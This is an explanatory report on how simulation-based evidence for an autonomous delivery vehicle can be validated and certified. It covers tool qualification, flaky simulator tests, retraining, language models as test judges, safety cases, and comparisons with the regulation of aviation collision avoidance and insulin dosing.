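ASAM's Open Simulation Interface (OSI) defines a common message format for sensor data, such as the positions of objects around a vehicle and the objects a simulated camera has detected. Engineers can therefore connect a new camera model without rewriting the braking software, but the format doesn't make the detections realistic.

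These standards make it easy to swap parts, including a validated camera model for an unvalidated one. The new assembly may run without an error message, so the pipeline needs a separate list of approved model versions.

### How much confidence a tool needs

The automotive standard ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to assess the software tools they use in safety-related development. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, a blog article by a tool vendor, explains the two questions involved. Tool impact concerns whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected. If there is a good argument that it could not, the impact is TI1, and otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection concerns how confident engineers are that they would prevent or notice the malfunction, from high (TD1) through medium (TD2) to everything else (TD3). Together the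 answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no further qualification. For the other two levels, itemis' *tool qualification*, a glossary entry from another vendor, lists four methods:

- documenting a relevant history of successful use;
- evaluating how the supplier developed the tool;
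- validating the tool against the requirements of its use;
- developing it to a safety standard.

The manufacturer of the delivery vehicle might classify its tools like this:

| Tool | Possible malfunction | Would anybody notice? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario generator | It leaves out crossings in heavy rain | Very probably, because a separate program counts the rain values in every batch | TI2, TD1: TCL1 |
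| Simulator | A coding error shortens the braking distance at some speeds | Perhaps, because 60 paired runs cover only some speeds | TI2, TD2: TCL2 |
| Automated judge | It passes some collisions | Probably not, because nobody re-examines passes | TI2, TD3: TCL3 |

The judge is the simplest of the three programs, but it gets the most demanding tool confidence level (TCL) because nothing checks its output. If the manufacturer has a second team write another judge and compares the two verdicts on every run, the original might move to TCL1. That could be cheaper than qualifying it, although both teams can misread a requirement in the same way.

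Siemens calls it misleading to advertise a tool as having "achieved" TCL2, because the level describes a particular use of the tool. It also rejects certificates that claim to cover all future versions. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (2021) likewise ties qualification to a specific application. It makes the tool's user fully responsible for qualification, though a supplier can help by providing a qualification kit of documents and tests.

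The tests used to qualify a tool can be fairly modest in scope. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) treats a verification tool as a black box and uses a set of test cases to check whether it detects violations, without requiring the set to cover everything the tool can do. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) generates more exact tests for programs that verify control models. These tests account for how each type of block in the model handles numbers, but cover only basic features of the modelling language.

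### Correct software with the wrong model

A qualified simulator can still contain a bad model. ASAM's *The trustworthiness of test environments* distinguishes model validation, which compares models with real experiments, from tool qualification, in which engineers specify a tool's uses and show that it meets those specifications.

If the specification gives the simulated tyres the grip of new ones, software that reproduces this grip exactly works correctly. Testing the code would not reveal that the real vehicles have worn tyres. Engineers should review the simulator's qualification when its version changes, even if the vehicle is the same, and repeat the validation when the vehicle gets a new type of tyre, even if the software is unchanged.

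### What another laboratory needs

A verdict is hard to check if nobody else can repeat the run. For the delivery vehicle, a complete record would contain at least:

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Versions | Fingerprints of the network, braking software, simulator, models and oracle; the operating system and graphics driver |
| Seeds | The starting numbers for every random process, such as pedestrian movement and sensor noise |
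| Parameters | The concrete scenario, time step, communication step, detection threshold and brake settings |
| Data | The road file, pedestrian figures and calibration measurements |
| Hardware | The processor, graphics card and memory, and how many simulations ran at once |
| Results | The full log, the verdict and every earlier attempt at the same test |

Hardware matters because some simulators schedule part of their work by the real clock. On a slow computer, a task may then finish at a different simulated time.

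The Modelica Association's *SSP Layered Standard Traceability* (2025) provides a common file format for much of this. For each step of a simulation task, engineers can record the input, procedure, output and rationale. They can also give a step a status, such as "validated", "approved" or "retracted", and every status entry must have a date and a responsible party. But the input, procedure, output and rationale fields are optional, so a file can comply with the format without recording the random seed. The Modelica Association cautions that good documentation doesn't guarantee a good process.

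### Tests that change their verdict

Even with a complete record, a second run may end differently. Engineers call a test flaky if its result changes while the scenario and the tested software stay the same. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number of safety violations varied between runs. These include scenarios that failed every time but with a varying number of violations, so fewer than 43.6% may have switched between pass and fail.

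In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, but those tests used a different driving system and different scenarios, none of which had pedestrians.

All 220 CARLA scenarios differed in some detail between runs. In 217, the difference appeared within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause lies in how the simulator sets up a scenario. Osikowicz and colleagues also suspect parallel tasks finishing in a varying order and rounding errors that grow over time. The CARLA version they used also had a known fault in its collision detection. The number of collisions with pedestrians varied much less than the number with vehicles. This is mildly reassuring for the delivery vehicle, though the car may have had little chance to hit a pedestrian in most of the scenarios.

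Other measurements vary so widely that a manufacturer can't use a rate measured on somebody else's simulator. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports that between 1% and 74% of tests changed their verdict, depending on the set-up and the requirement. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that collision outcomes changed in 187 of 6,158 scenarios, about 3%.

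Suppose the delivery vehicle hits the pedestrian in 20% of runs of one scenario, so a single run passes 80% of the time. Many software teams automatically repeat a failed test and accept it if a later attempt passes. With up to three attempts, this practice would record a failure only if all three failed, which happens 0.8% of the time. Running the scenario ten times and keeping every result would reveal at least one collision 89% of the time. When Amini and colleagues ran each test several times and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs.

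Discarding flaky tests is risky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) left out the 1% to 5% of its test cases that were flaky, which was sensible for a dataset used to train a selection program. In a certification campaign, the discarded tests would probably include many near the limit of the vehicle's ability to stop in time. The manufacturer should report every run and find out whether the variation in results comes from the simulator or the vehicle. To estimate a failure rate, it should average the repeated runs of each scenario, because counting only the worst run would overstate the rate.

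Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 randomly generated scenarios ten times each before the main tests. At five minutes per run, that takes at least 25 hours.

Huai and colleagues made failures repeatable by recording the messages exchanged inside the Apollo driving system and replaying them to its planning module alone, which gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. They reliably reproduced the faulty decisions behind all 658 collisions they examined, in 44% to 78% less time than rerunning whole scenarios took. Replay helps engineers repair a fault, but it is an open-loop test, so they can't use it to check whether the repaired vehicle would stop.

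### Which evidence survives retraining

Suppose engineers retrain the delivery vehicle's network to recognise half-hidden pedestrians sooner. The pipeline has a list of what each piece of evidence depends on. When the network's fingerprint changes, it withdraws every result that depended on the old one:

| Evidence | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Traffic data on how often hazardous crossings occur | Yes, unless the vehicle will now drive elsewhere |
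| Track tests of the brake model | Yes, because the brakes and tyres are the same |
| Qualification of the simulator | Yes, if its version and use are the same |
| 2,995 simulated passes | No, because the old network produced them |
| Verdicts of the 60 paired runs | No, although the recorded images remain useful |

Engineers can run the new network on the recorded track images to measure when it detects each pedestrian. The old network's decisions had no effect on the images until it braked. If the new network reacts later than the old one, the remaining images show a vehicle that is already slowing down, and the engineers need a new track run.

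The list of dependencies includes only those that people recorded. If somebody adjusted the blur of the simulated camera until the old network reacted as it did on the track, the camera model depends on the old network too. If nobody recorded this dependency, the pipeline will wrongly keep the validation of the camera model after the network is replaced.

The manufacturer can repeat all the simulated crossings or select tests according to what changed. In conventional software, engineers can often run only the tests that use the altered code. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so every test may use something that changed.

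Suppose 15% of the 2,995 crossings involve half-hidden pedestrians, and after retraining the network the manufacturer reruns only those 449 and keeps the old passes for the other 2,546. If the retrained network fails in 2 of every 1,000 crossings with fully visible pedestrians, the 449 reruns cannot reveal these failures. Rerunning all the crossings would have a 99.4% chance of revealing at least one.

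Full retesting risks tuning the network to the tests, so each update needs a fresh random sample. Running only selected tests makes sense for quick checks during development and for track tests, which are expensive. For the final simulated evidence, it would save only about seven hours of simulation, which is too little to justify the risk.

### Tests and verdicts from language models

Language models can write test programs quickly, but these can be flaky too. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) describes a study by Berndt and colleagues of tests for database systems. Tests written by language models were often flakier than the existing ones, largely because the order of the data varied. A similar mistake in the delivery vehicle's oracle could be serious. If the oracle always treats the first pedestrian in the list as the one crossing, it may sometimes measure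 the distance to somebody on the pavement.

Language models can also read the results. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes one that extracts measurements from a traffic simulator's output and writes a summary. A more ambitious use is to let a model decide whether a test passed. Its accuracy depends heavily on the task:

- In *SynthTools* (2025), a model judged whether simulated software tools had responded according to their specifications. It was right in 680 of 698 cases, or 97%.
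- In *MobileGym* (2026), a model judged whether an AI agent had completed tasks on a real phone. People checked 148 verdicts and found 12 wrong (8.1%). All 12 were among the 118 less obvious cases, where the error rate was 10.2%. A second model had the same overall error rate.
- In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash answered only about 35% and 34% of questions about unusual driving videos correctly. Newer models may do better, but these results give no support for letting such a model judge a crossing from video.

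An 8.1% error rate would be too high to test a target of 1 failure in 1,000. Over 2,995 runs that the vehicle had passed, it would produce about 243 false failures. After dismissing two hundred false failures, engineers would be inclined to dismiss a real one too.

In the driving-video study, a separate model graded the answers five times, and the average scores varied by only a fraction of a percentage point. This consistency doesn't establish that the grades were correct, because a consistent bias would have produced equally steady scores.

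Several judges may also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that another automated judge had got wrong with high confidence. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected from independent judges. A majority vote would therefore have corrected few of these errors.

Language models may outperform purpose-built checks on some tasks. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) compares ways of deciding which answers to trust from simulators written by language models. On one set, a judge using Claude Sonnet accepted 94.1% of the answers without accepting a wrong one, while a purpose-built check called Vouch accepted 84.2%. The judge's advantage was not statistically reliable when whole runs were the unit of analysis.

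*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) considers language models a viable alternative to human evaluators for basic quality and security checks, and calls for more research on complex cases. The main verdict on the delivery vehicle doesn't require a language model, because a short formula can determine whether the vehicle stopped in time. A language model would be more useful for grouping failures, or for flagging cases where the formula may be unfair, such as braking for a pedestrian who stops at the kerb. If a manufacturer did use a language model to detect collisions, it would have to test the model on 299 known collisions without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the model misses at most 1% of collisions.

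### Updating the safety case, and who decides

Software can keep parts of a safety case current. After each batch, it can update the pass count, recalculate the failure bound and link to the new logs. It can also mark evidence as retracted when a fingerprint changes. The traceability format supports this with status entries and identifiers that must change whenever the information in a file changes.

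Automatically withdrawing evidence is safer than automatically approving it. The manufacturer loses time if the pipeline wrongly withdraws the track tests of the brakes, but people may get hurt if it wrongly keeps the paired runs of the old network. Automatic withdrawal also fits Singh and colleagues' rule that the weakest evidence limits the claim. The pipeline could suspend the claim about real roads as soon as the paired runs expire, and a person would have to reinstate it.

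Test results alone are not enough to decide what failure rate is tolerable, whether the list of dependencies is complete, or whether an odd collision was caused by a fault in the vehicle or in the simulator. Someone has to make these judgments and accept responsibility for the release. An AI system can prepare these decisions, but if it also wrote the tests and judged the results, its approval adds little independent evidence.

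People make mistakes too. The 2022 work on test selection notes that expert verdicts depend on experience and can be subjective. An engineer who approves results after reading a summary has checked very little. It would be more useful for engineers to examine every failure, every run without a verdict and a random sample of passes, without seeing the automated verdict. If 1% of the recorded passes were wrong, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one, though the engineer would still have to recognise the error.

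## How certification bodies use simulated evidence

Unlike the engineer who re-examines a sample of passes, the assessor who decides on the certificate may be seeing the delivery vehicle and its toolchain for the first time. The assessor couldn't tell from a list of 2,995 passes what the manufacturer thinks they prove, so the manufacturer submits them as part of a safety case.

### One branch of a safety case

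A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false, such as "the vehicle stops for pedestrians". Evidence is a record, such as a test result or a calculation. An argument is a set of reasons why the evidence supports the claim.

As Locherer and colleagues describe it, engineers start from the claim that the system is acceptably safe and divide that claim into narrower ones until evidence can confirm each one directly. They also have to justify every division, because the narrow claims can all be true while the broad one is false. This could happen if the safety case had one claim about adults and one about children, and neither covered people in wheelchairs.

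For the delivery vehicle, one broad claim is that it fails in at most 1 of 1,000 hazardous crossings. The manufacturer has already divided this allowance, with 0.8 for the network and 0.2 for the computer and the brakes. The braking branch could look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the network reports the pedestrian within four images, the vehicle fails to stop in time in at most 0.2 of 1,000 hazardous crossings |
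| Context | Dry streets, speeds up to 40 km/h, one named software version |
| Argument | In simulation the vehicle always stops with room to spare, and the spare room is larger than the simulator's error |
| Evidence | About 150,000 random simulated crossings without a failure |
| Evidence | 60 paired runs that measure the simulator's error |
| Evidence | Records showing that the tools worked and that the tested version is the one on sale |
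| Assumption | The simulator's errors follow a bell curve |

In this branch, the simulator passes the pedestrian's position to the braking software at the time of the fourth image, as if the network had just output it, so the branch needs no simulated images.

The allowance of 0.2 in 1,000 is 0.02%. Suppose the manufacturer assigns 0.002% to failures in simulation and 0.018% to the simulator's error. By the rule of three, the first part takes about 150,000 passes, which a thousand simulators can complete in 25 minutes. For the second part, the simulator's stopping distances were 0.3 m too short on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The stricter limit raises the statistical factor from 3.73 to about 4.24:

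`margin = 0.3 + 4.24 × 0.4 ≈ 2.0 m`

At 40 km/h the vehicle needs 12.2 m to stop, so the simulations support the claim only for pedestrians who appear at least 14.2 m ahead. If the vehicle slowed to 36 km/h near parked vans, it would stop in 10.25 m, which leaves enough room in the 12.5 m scenario.

The detection branch needs different evidence, such as recordings of 3,744 real pedestrians, all of whom the network detects within four images. The two branches together rely on three statistical bounds, each with 95% confidence, so the broad claim holds with at least 85% confidence. An assessor who sees the whole structure can question each part separately. The bell-curve assumption deserves the most attention because it is the weak point of the margin method.

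### Replacing, extending or choosing physical tests

How good the simulator has to be depends on what the manufacturer does with its results.

If simulation replaces a physical test, a false pass goes unnoticed until a later stage of testing or until the product is in use.

If simulation extends physical tests, engineers run a few physical tests and simulate the conditions between them. For example, they might brake the real vehicle from 20, 30 and 40 km/h and simulate the speeds in between. The track results show whether the simulator is right at those three speeds, and the engineers have to explain in the safety case why it should also be right at the others. The braking branch works this way, with 60 track runs supporting 150,000 simulated ones.

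If simulation is used only to choose which physical tests to run, its results don't have to count as evidence. Fremont and colleagues used simulation this way to pick seven scenarios for their test track. A poor simulator would have wasted their track time, but every track result would still have been valid.

Manufacturers can blur these roles. A manufacturer might report that it simulated a million crossings and confirmed the ten most dangerous on a track. The track tests are good evidence about those ten crossings but much weaker evidence that the simulator was right about the other 999,990, because the manufacturer used the simulator's results to choose which crossings to test.

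### Four regimes compared

Regulators in different industries give simulation different roles:

| | Automated vehicles | Machinery with AI safety functions | Aircraft collision avoidance | Automatic insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | An approval authority or its technical service | A notified body | The aviation authority, with standards committees | The US Food and Drug Administration |
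| What they receive | Safety case, audit records and test results | Technical documentation, with a sample machine or access to the quality system | Simulated encounters and flight tests | Simulation results, then clinical trials |
| What simulation may replace | Some tests, but never all | No specific rule, so the notified body decides | Measurements of collision risk that nobody could make in flight | Animal trials, but not human trials |
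| After approval | The manufacturer monitors the fleet and reports incidents | General product safety duties, with AI-specific ones due by August 2028 | Authorities monitor the system's alerts | The manufacturer reports injuries and malfunctions |

### Automated vehicles

Under both the EU and the UN rules, the assessor first audits the company's safety management system, which is how the company finds and handles hazards from design until the last vehicle is taken out of service. The assessor then reviews the safety case and the tests that support it. Simulation covers large numbers of crossings, track tests cover dangerous ones using a dummy, and public-road tests cover unscripted situations.

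Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft UN rules, notes that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. The rules set no numerical performance limits. They require, for example, that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and leave it to the manufacturer to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable.

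The EU's rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space, are much more specific. EU law had limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026 the European Commission lifted this limit for valet parking and added an annex of technical requirements. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path.

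The annex also lists test scenarios. Testers place an object behind a curve, at the top and bottom of a ramp, and in the middle of a parking space. They move objects into the car's path from hidden positions, cover its sensors and interrupt its wireless connection. In one scenario, they put hard-to-detect objects, such as ones with little contrast to the background, at random places in the car's path, which is the closest any of these rules come to testing for the coat printed with bricks.

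The manufacturer selects the scenarios that fit its car parks, but the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can add scenarios. This gives the authority more control than it has over coverage metrics under the UN rules. The new annex doesn't mention simulation, and its steps read like instructions for people on a test site. The general EU rules on simulation still apply to the rest of the approval.

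One definition in the annex is circular. Several tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could therefore be tested with a larger child. The authority has the power to add scenarios and should use it to cover smaller road users.

### The legal status of the UN rules

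On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted twice on the same technical rules, because two international agreements with different members govern vehicle regulations.

The first vote was on UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July still calls the text a draft. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months of the notice, the regulation would be adopted and enter into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027. UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month, which is sooner than the procedure allows.

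According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the agreement has 62 parties, so 13 would have to object to block the rules. More than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour, so a block is unlikely. A country can also opt out without stopping the others.

Once the regulation applies, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks, so the quality of the first assessment matters in all of them. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that only accept another country's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British representative answered that the provision applied only to the authority that grants the approval. A manufacturer may be able to choose where to seek approval, and could choose the authority that asks the fewest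 questions about its simulator.

The second vote established Global Technical Regulation 26 under a 1998 agreement. Twelve parties supported it, including the United States, China and the EU, and three abstained, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, explains that each party is expected to start its own process to adopt the rules, and to give its reasons in writing if it can't.

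In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective. Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the UN text into its regulations. China is preparing a national regulation that follows the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments to the UN text, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

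### Machinery

From 20 January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require a notified body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A typical example is a camera that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is open to argument whether the term covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The Danish Technological Institute, which runs a notified body, says in *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* that the term includes software that learned from data before it went into operation.

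The manufacturer can choose between three routes, which Locherer and colleagues set out:

| Route | What the notified body examines | Where it suits the robot camera |
|---|---|---|
| Type examination (module B), followed by the manufacturer's own production control (module C) | The design, its documentation and a sample | A camera that the manufacturer produces in series |
| Full quality assurance (module H) | The manufacturer's quality system | A company that develops many such cameras |
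| Unit verification (module G) | Each individual product | A single camera system for one unusual factory |

In a type examination, the notified body sees the simulation results for one version of the camera. Under full quality assurance, it can also examine how the company validates its simulator and what the company does after retraining the network. The second route is probably more informative for a product that changes every few months.

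In another step of Locherer and colleagues' procedure, the notified body assesses the product under the AI Act. European Union lawmakers removed that step in July 2026 with Regulation 2026/1744. The regulation moved machinery into the group of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. The Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will include requirements for quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

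For about 18 months, notified bodies will assess learned safety functions under machinery law that has no such requirements yet. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act. If a product complies with a standard that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding machinery requirements. The regulation also lets member states allow tests of these systems in real conditions, which could provide physical runs to pair with simulated ones.

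Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act requires a safety case, but Locherer and colleagues propose that manufacturers submit one in a form that an assessor can check without retesting the complete system. They call this an efficient assurance argument. Its claims must be precise enough to measure, its models and assumptions must be open to checking, and its reasoning must lead step by step to the evidence. Manufacturers should build the argument during development and reuse proven methods and tools.

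Locherer and colleagues also explain why a traditional test catalogue is a poor substitute. Some catalogues require a sensor to detect a black cylinder, which is a reasonable test of a conventional sensor, but a neural network can learn to recognise the cylinder and still overlook people. The researchers suggest that certifiers could create representative test data that developers never see. This would be expensive, and they acknowledge that small companies may struggle with the cost of their approach as a whole.

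### Aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The older version, TCAS II, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described how aircraft move, how sensors err and how bad each outcome would be. A program then calculated the best advice for every situation and stored it in a large table.

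Near-collisions are too rare and too dangerous to stage in large numbers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore used American radar recordings to build encounter models, which are statistical models that generate pairs of realistic flight paths. Engineers simulate each encounter twice, once with the system and once without it. They count near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically of each other, and calculate a risk ratio:

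`risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)`

In an invented example, a million simulated encounters lead to 2,000 near collisions without a collision avoidance system and 200 with it, a risk ratio of 0.1. Of the 200, perhaps 160 would have happened anyway, and the system caused the other 40 by sending an aircraft the wrong way. Engineers report these induced near collisions separately because a low risk ratio could otherwise hide them. They also count unnecessary alerts, which pilots learn to ignore.

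The ratio of near collisions with the system to near collisions without it is less sensitive to some errors than a failure rate is. If real encounters are twice as frequent as the designers thought, both numbers double and the ratio stays the same. But if the model contains too few encounters in which an aircraft turns at the last moment, and the system handles those badly, the ratio will be too low.

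Pilots are another source of error. Engineers commonly assume in simulations that a pilot begins to respond after 5 s. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a controller's order to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. Engineers therefore also simulate pilots who respond late or not at all.

From 2013 the FAA tested prototypes in flight. These flights could show that the sensors, software and displays worked together, but there were far too few of them to measure a risk ratio, so simulation extended them. In 2018 the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published the standard for the airliner version. A manufacturer has to show that its unit follows the standard but doesn't need to repeat the whole risk calculation.

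### The diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, but too much can lower their blood sugar dangerously. In an automatic system, a sensor measures blood sugar, a program calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. Researchers used to test such programs on animals before trying them on people.

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua in place of some animal trials. The simulator has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), each of whom digests meals and responds to insulin differently. The underlying model came from experiments in which 204 volunteers without diabetes ate a meal containing sugar that researchers could trace through the body.

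Simulation fully replaced animal tests here, but not human trials. The simulator had to predict how human patients would respond better than animal tests could, which is a lower standard than matching a human trial. Its developers, Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, wrote in 2009 that good results in simulation did not guarantee good results in patients, and they regarded simulation as a way to reject bad programs before clinical trials. Control-IQ, a commercial system that grew out of the Virginia group's work, still went through a six-month trial with 168 participants before the FDA authorised it in 2019.

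The simulator also had weaknesses when the FDA accepted it. In the 2013 version, its developers revised how the virtual patients respond to low blood sugar, the harmful effect of an insulin overdose.

The FDA's November 2023 guidance on the credibility of simulations applies to medical devices in general. An applicant first states which question the simulation should help answer and how it will be used. The applicant then judges the risk of relying on the model by how much the decision depends on it and how badly a wrong decision could hurt somebody. A simulation that helps choose the starting dose for a supervised trial needs less evidence than one that alone justifies a dose limit for home use. The EU's criticality assessment for vehicle simulators uses much the same two factors.

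The guidance consists of recommendations for models built from physics or physiology. It does not cover purely data-driven models, so following it would not be enough for an applicant to justify a simulator trained on recordings of the human body or a street.

### Does the same reasoning work for a camera?

Regulators had good reasons to accept simulation in aviation and diabetes research, because the tested programs take in only a few numbers. The collision avoidance system ACAS X works with the positions and speeds of aircraft, and an insulin program works mainly with a blood sugar reading every few minutes. Engineers can measure the typical errors in these numbers and reproduce them in the simulation. By contrast, a colour camera with a million pixels supplies three million numbers per image, and nobody knows in advance which combinations will cause a neural network to make mistakes.

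Radar had also provided independent data on how aircraft actually fly, whatever collision avoidance system they carried. No comparable record exists of how often pedestrians wear clothes that blend into the background. Finally, further safeguards followed both simulations: flight tests in one case and trials under medical supervision in the other.

Learning itself is not the main obstacle, since some neural networks can be verified mathematically. Researchers have compressed the decision table for a version of ACAS X for drones into 45 small neural networks. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that some of these networks give the right kind of advice for every input within stated ranges. Such a proof is feasible because each network has only five inputs, all numbers with a clear meaning. A network that interprets camera images has no full specification to prove anything against.

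The delivery vehicle's braking branch therefore resembles the two accepted cases, but the detection branch does not. The braking branch takes speeds and distances as inputs, and the manufacturer can measure the errors on a track.

Errors in the simulated images would still distort a risk ratio. To calculate the ratio, the manufacturer could simulate each crossing twice, once with its vehicle and once with the model of a competent human driver, and compare the collisions. Errors in the number of crossings would cancel out. But the driver model doesn't use the images, so images that are too clear would lower only the vehicle's collision count.

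### Can assessors judge this evidence?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group that supports the UN rules overall, doubts that outside assessors have the technical capacity to evaluate the full complexity of automated driving. For machinery, Locherer and colleagues mention a possible shortage of notified bodies. The Danish Technological Institute advertises itself as one of the few organisations in Europe approved to examine learned safety functions.

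Regulation 2026/1744 partly addresses this for products that remain fully under the AI Act. Its list of codes shows which technologies a notified body is competent to assess, such as AI that processes images and video. But the list has no code for machinery, because the regulation removed machinery from those products, so the bodies that will examine robot cameras don't need to declare this competence under the AI Act.

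An assessor can test a simulator without being able to build one. Once the manufacturer has frozen its simulator, the assessor could choose 20 crossings and ask for the predicted stopping point in each. Both sides would then watch the same crossings run on the track. This takes a few hours and little knowledge of software. It would expose a bad brake model quickly, but even 20 correct predictions would show with 95% confidence only that the simulator is wrong in at most about 14% of such crossings. Judging claims about rare failures takes statistical training, so authorities would have to hire people who have it or pay to train their staff.

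### Manufacturers that judge their own simulators

A manufacturer chooses the simulator, sets the limit on its error and reports whether the simulator meets that limit. Because the manufacturer profits if the simulator passes, it has an incentive to set a generous limit. That incentive remains even though there are fair arguments for the arrangement, since nobody else knows the vehicle as well and the manufacturer is liable if people get hurt.

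The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls the UN credibility requirements extremely prescriptive, since some extend to the qualifications of individual employees, but also complains that they don't define how much validation is sufficient. Both criticisms can be true because the requirements describe the process in detail but are vague about the result. Tying the required margin to the simulator's measured error would address the second criticism and might allow regulators to relax some of the requirements behind the first.

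Regulators could also give every applicant the same independent simulator, as with the diabetes programs. Results would then be comparable, and no manufacturer could adjust the simulator in its own favour. However, manufacturers would tune their products to the shared simulator, and an error in it would affect every product. The simulator may also not be fully independent, since the Virginia researchers who helped build the diabetes simulator also developed insulin programs.

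The Danish Technological Institute advises on the design of AI safety functions and also offers certification through its own certification body, Dancert. A manufacturer's competitors and the public would reasonably want to know that the people who approved a design did not help create it.

For the delivery vehicle, the simplest protection is to let the assessor choose part of the evidence. If the manufacturer picks 60 paired runs and the assessor picks another 20 after the simulator is frozen, the manufacturer can't prepare for those 20. A clear difference between the two sets would be a warning sign.

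### Secret evidence

The public usually can't read a safety case. Manufacturers fear that competitors would learn from it, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that parts of the UN rules could put confidential business information at risk. The authority can still assess the documents in confidence, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes that the authority overlooked. Under mutual recognition, most of the countries where the vehicle drives will not have done their own assessment.

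A manufacturer could publish a lot without revealing how its product works. For the delivery vehicle, this might include the claims, the operating domain, the number of simulated and paired runs, the four counts of matching and differing verdicts, and the required margin. The network, the simulator's code and the training images could stay secret. Locherer and colleagues similarly say that a well-divided argument can show assessors that a limited disclosure is enough. Lincoln Laboratory has publicly released encounter models for aviation, which is about as competitive as the car industry.

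### After the certificate

Monitoring in service can correct a certificate that was based on a wrong simulation. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authority. The vehicles must also store data that help reconstruct what happened.

Suppose 1,000 delivery vehicles in service meet a total of 5,000 hazardous crossings a year. If the safety case is right, the authority should expect up to five collisions a year. It decides in advance to reopen the approval if there are ten or more in a year. A fleet that just meets its target would reach ten by chance in about 3% of years. If the true failure rate is three times the target, the fleet will hit about 15 people a year and reach ten collisions in about 93% of years, so the authority will probably discover the error within a year.

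Near misses could give an earlier warning because they are more common, as long as something other than the braking network triggers the recording.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers the UN reporting threshold of "medical attention" too broad, since it could include somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. That objection is sensible if the aim is to count serious accidents, but minor collisions are just as informative for checking the safety case. A vehicle that brakes 0.1 s late may graze one pedestrian at 13 km/h and kill another who stepped out a few metres closer. The authority would learn about the fault sooner if the first collision were reported.
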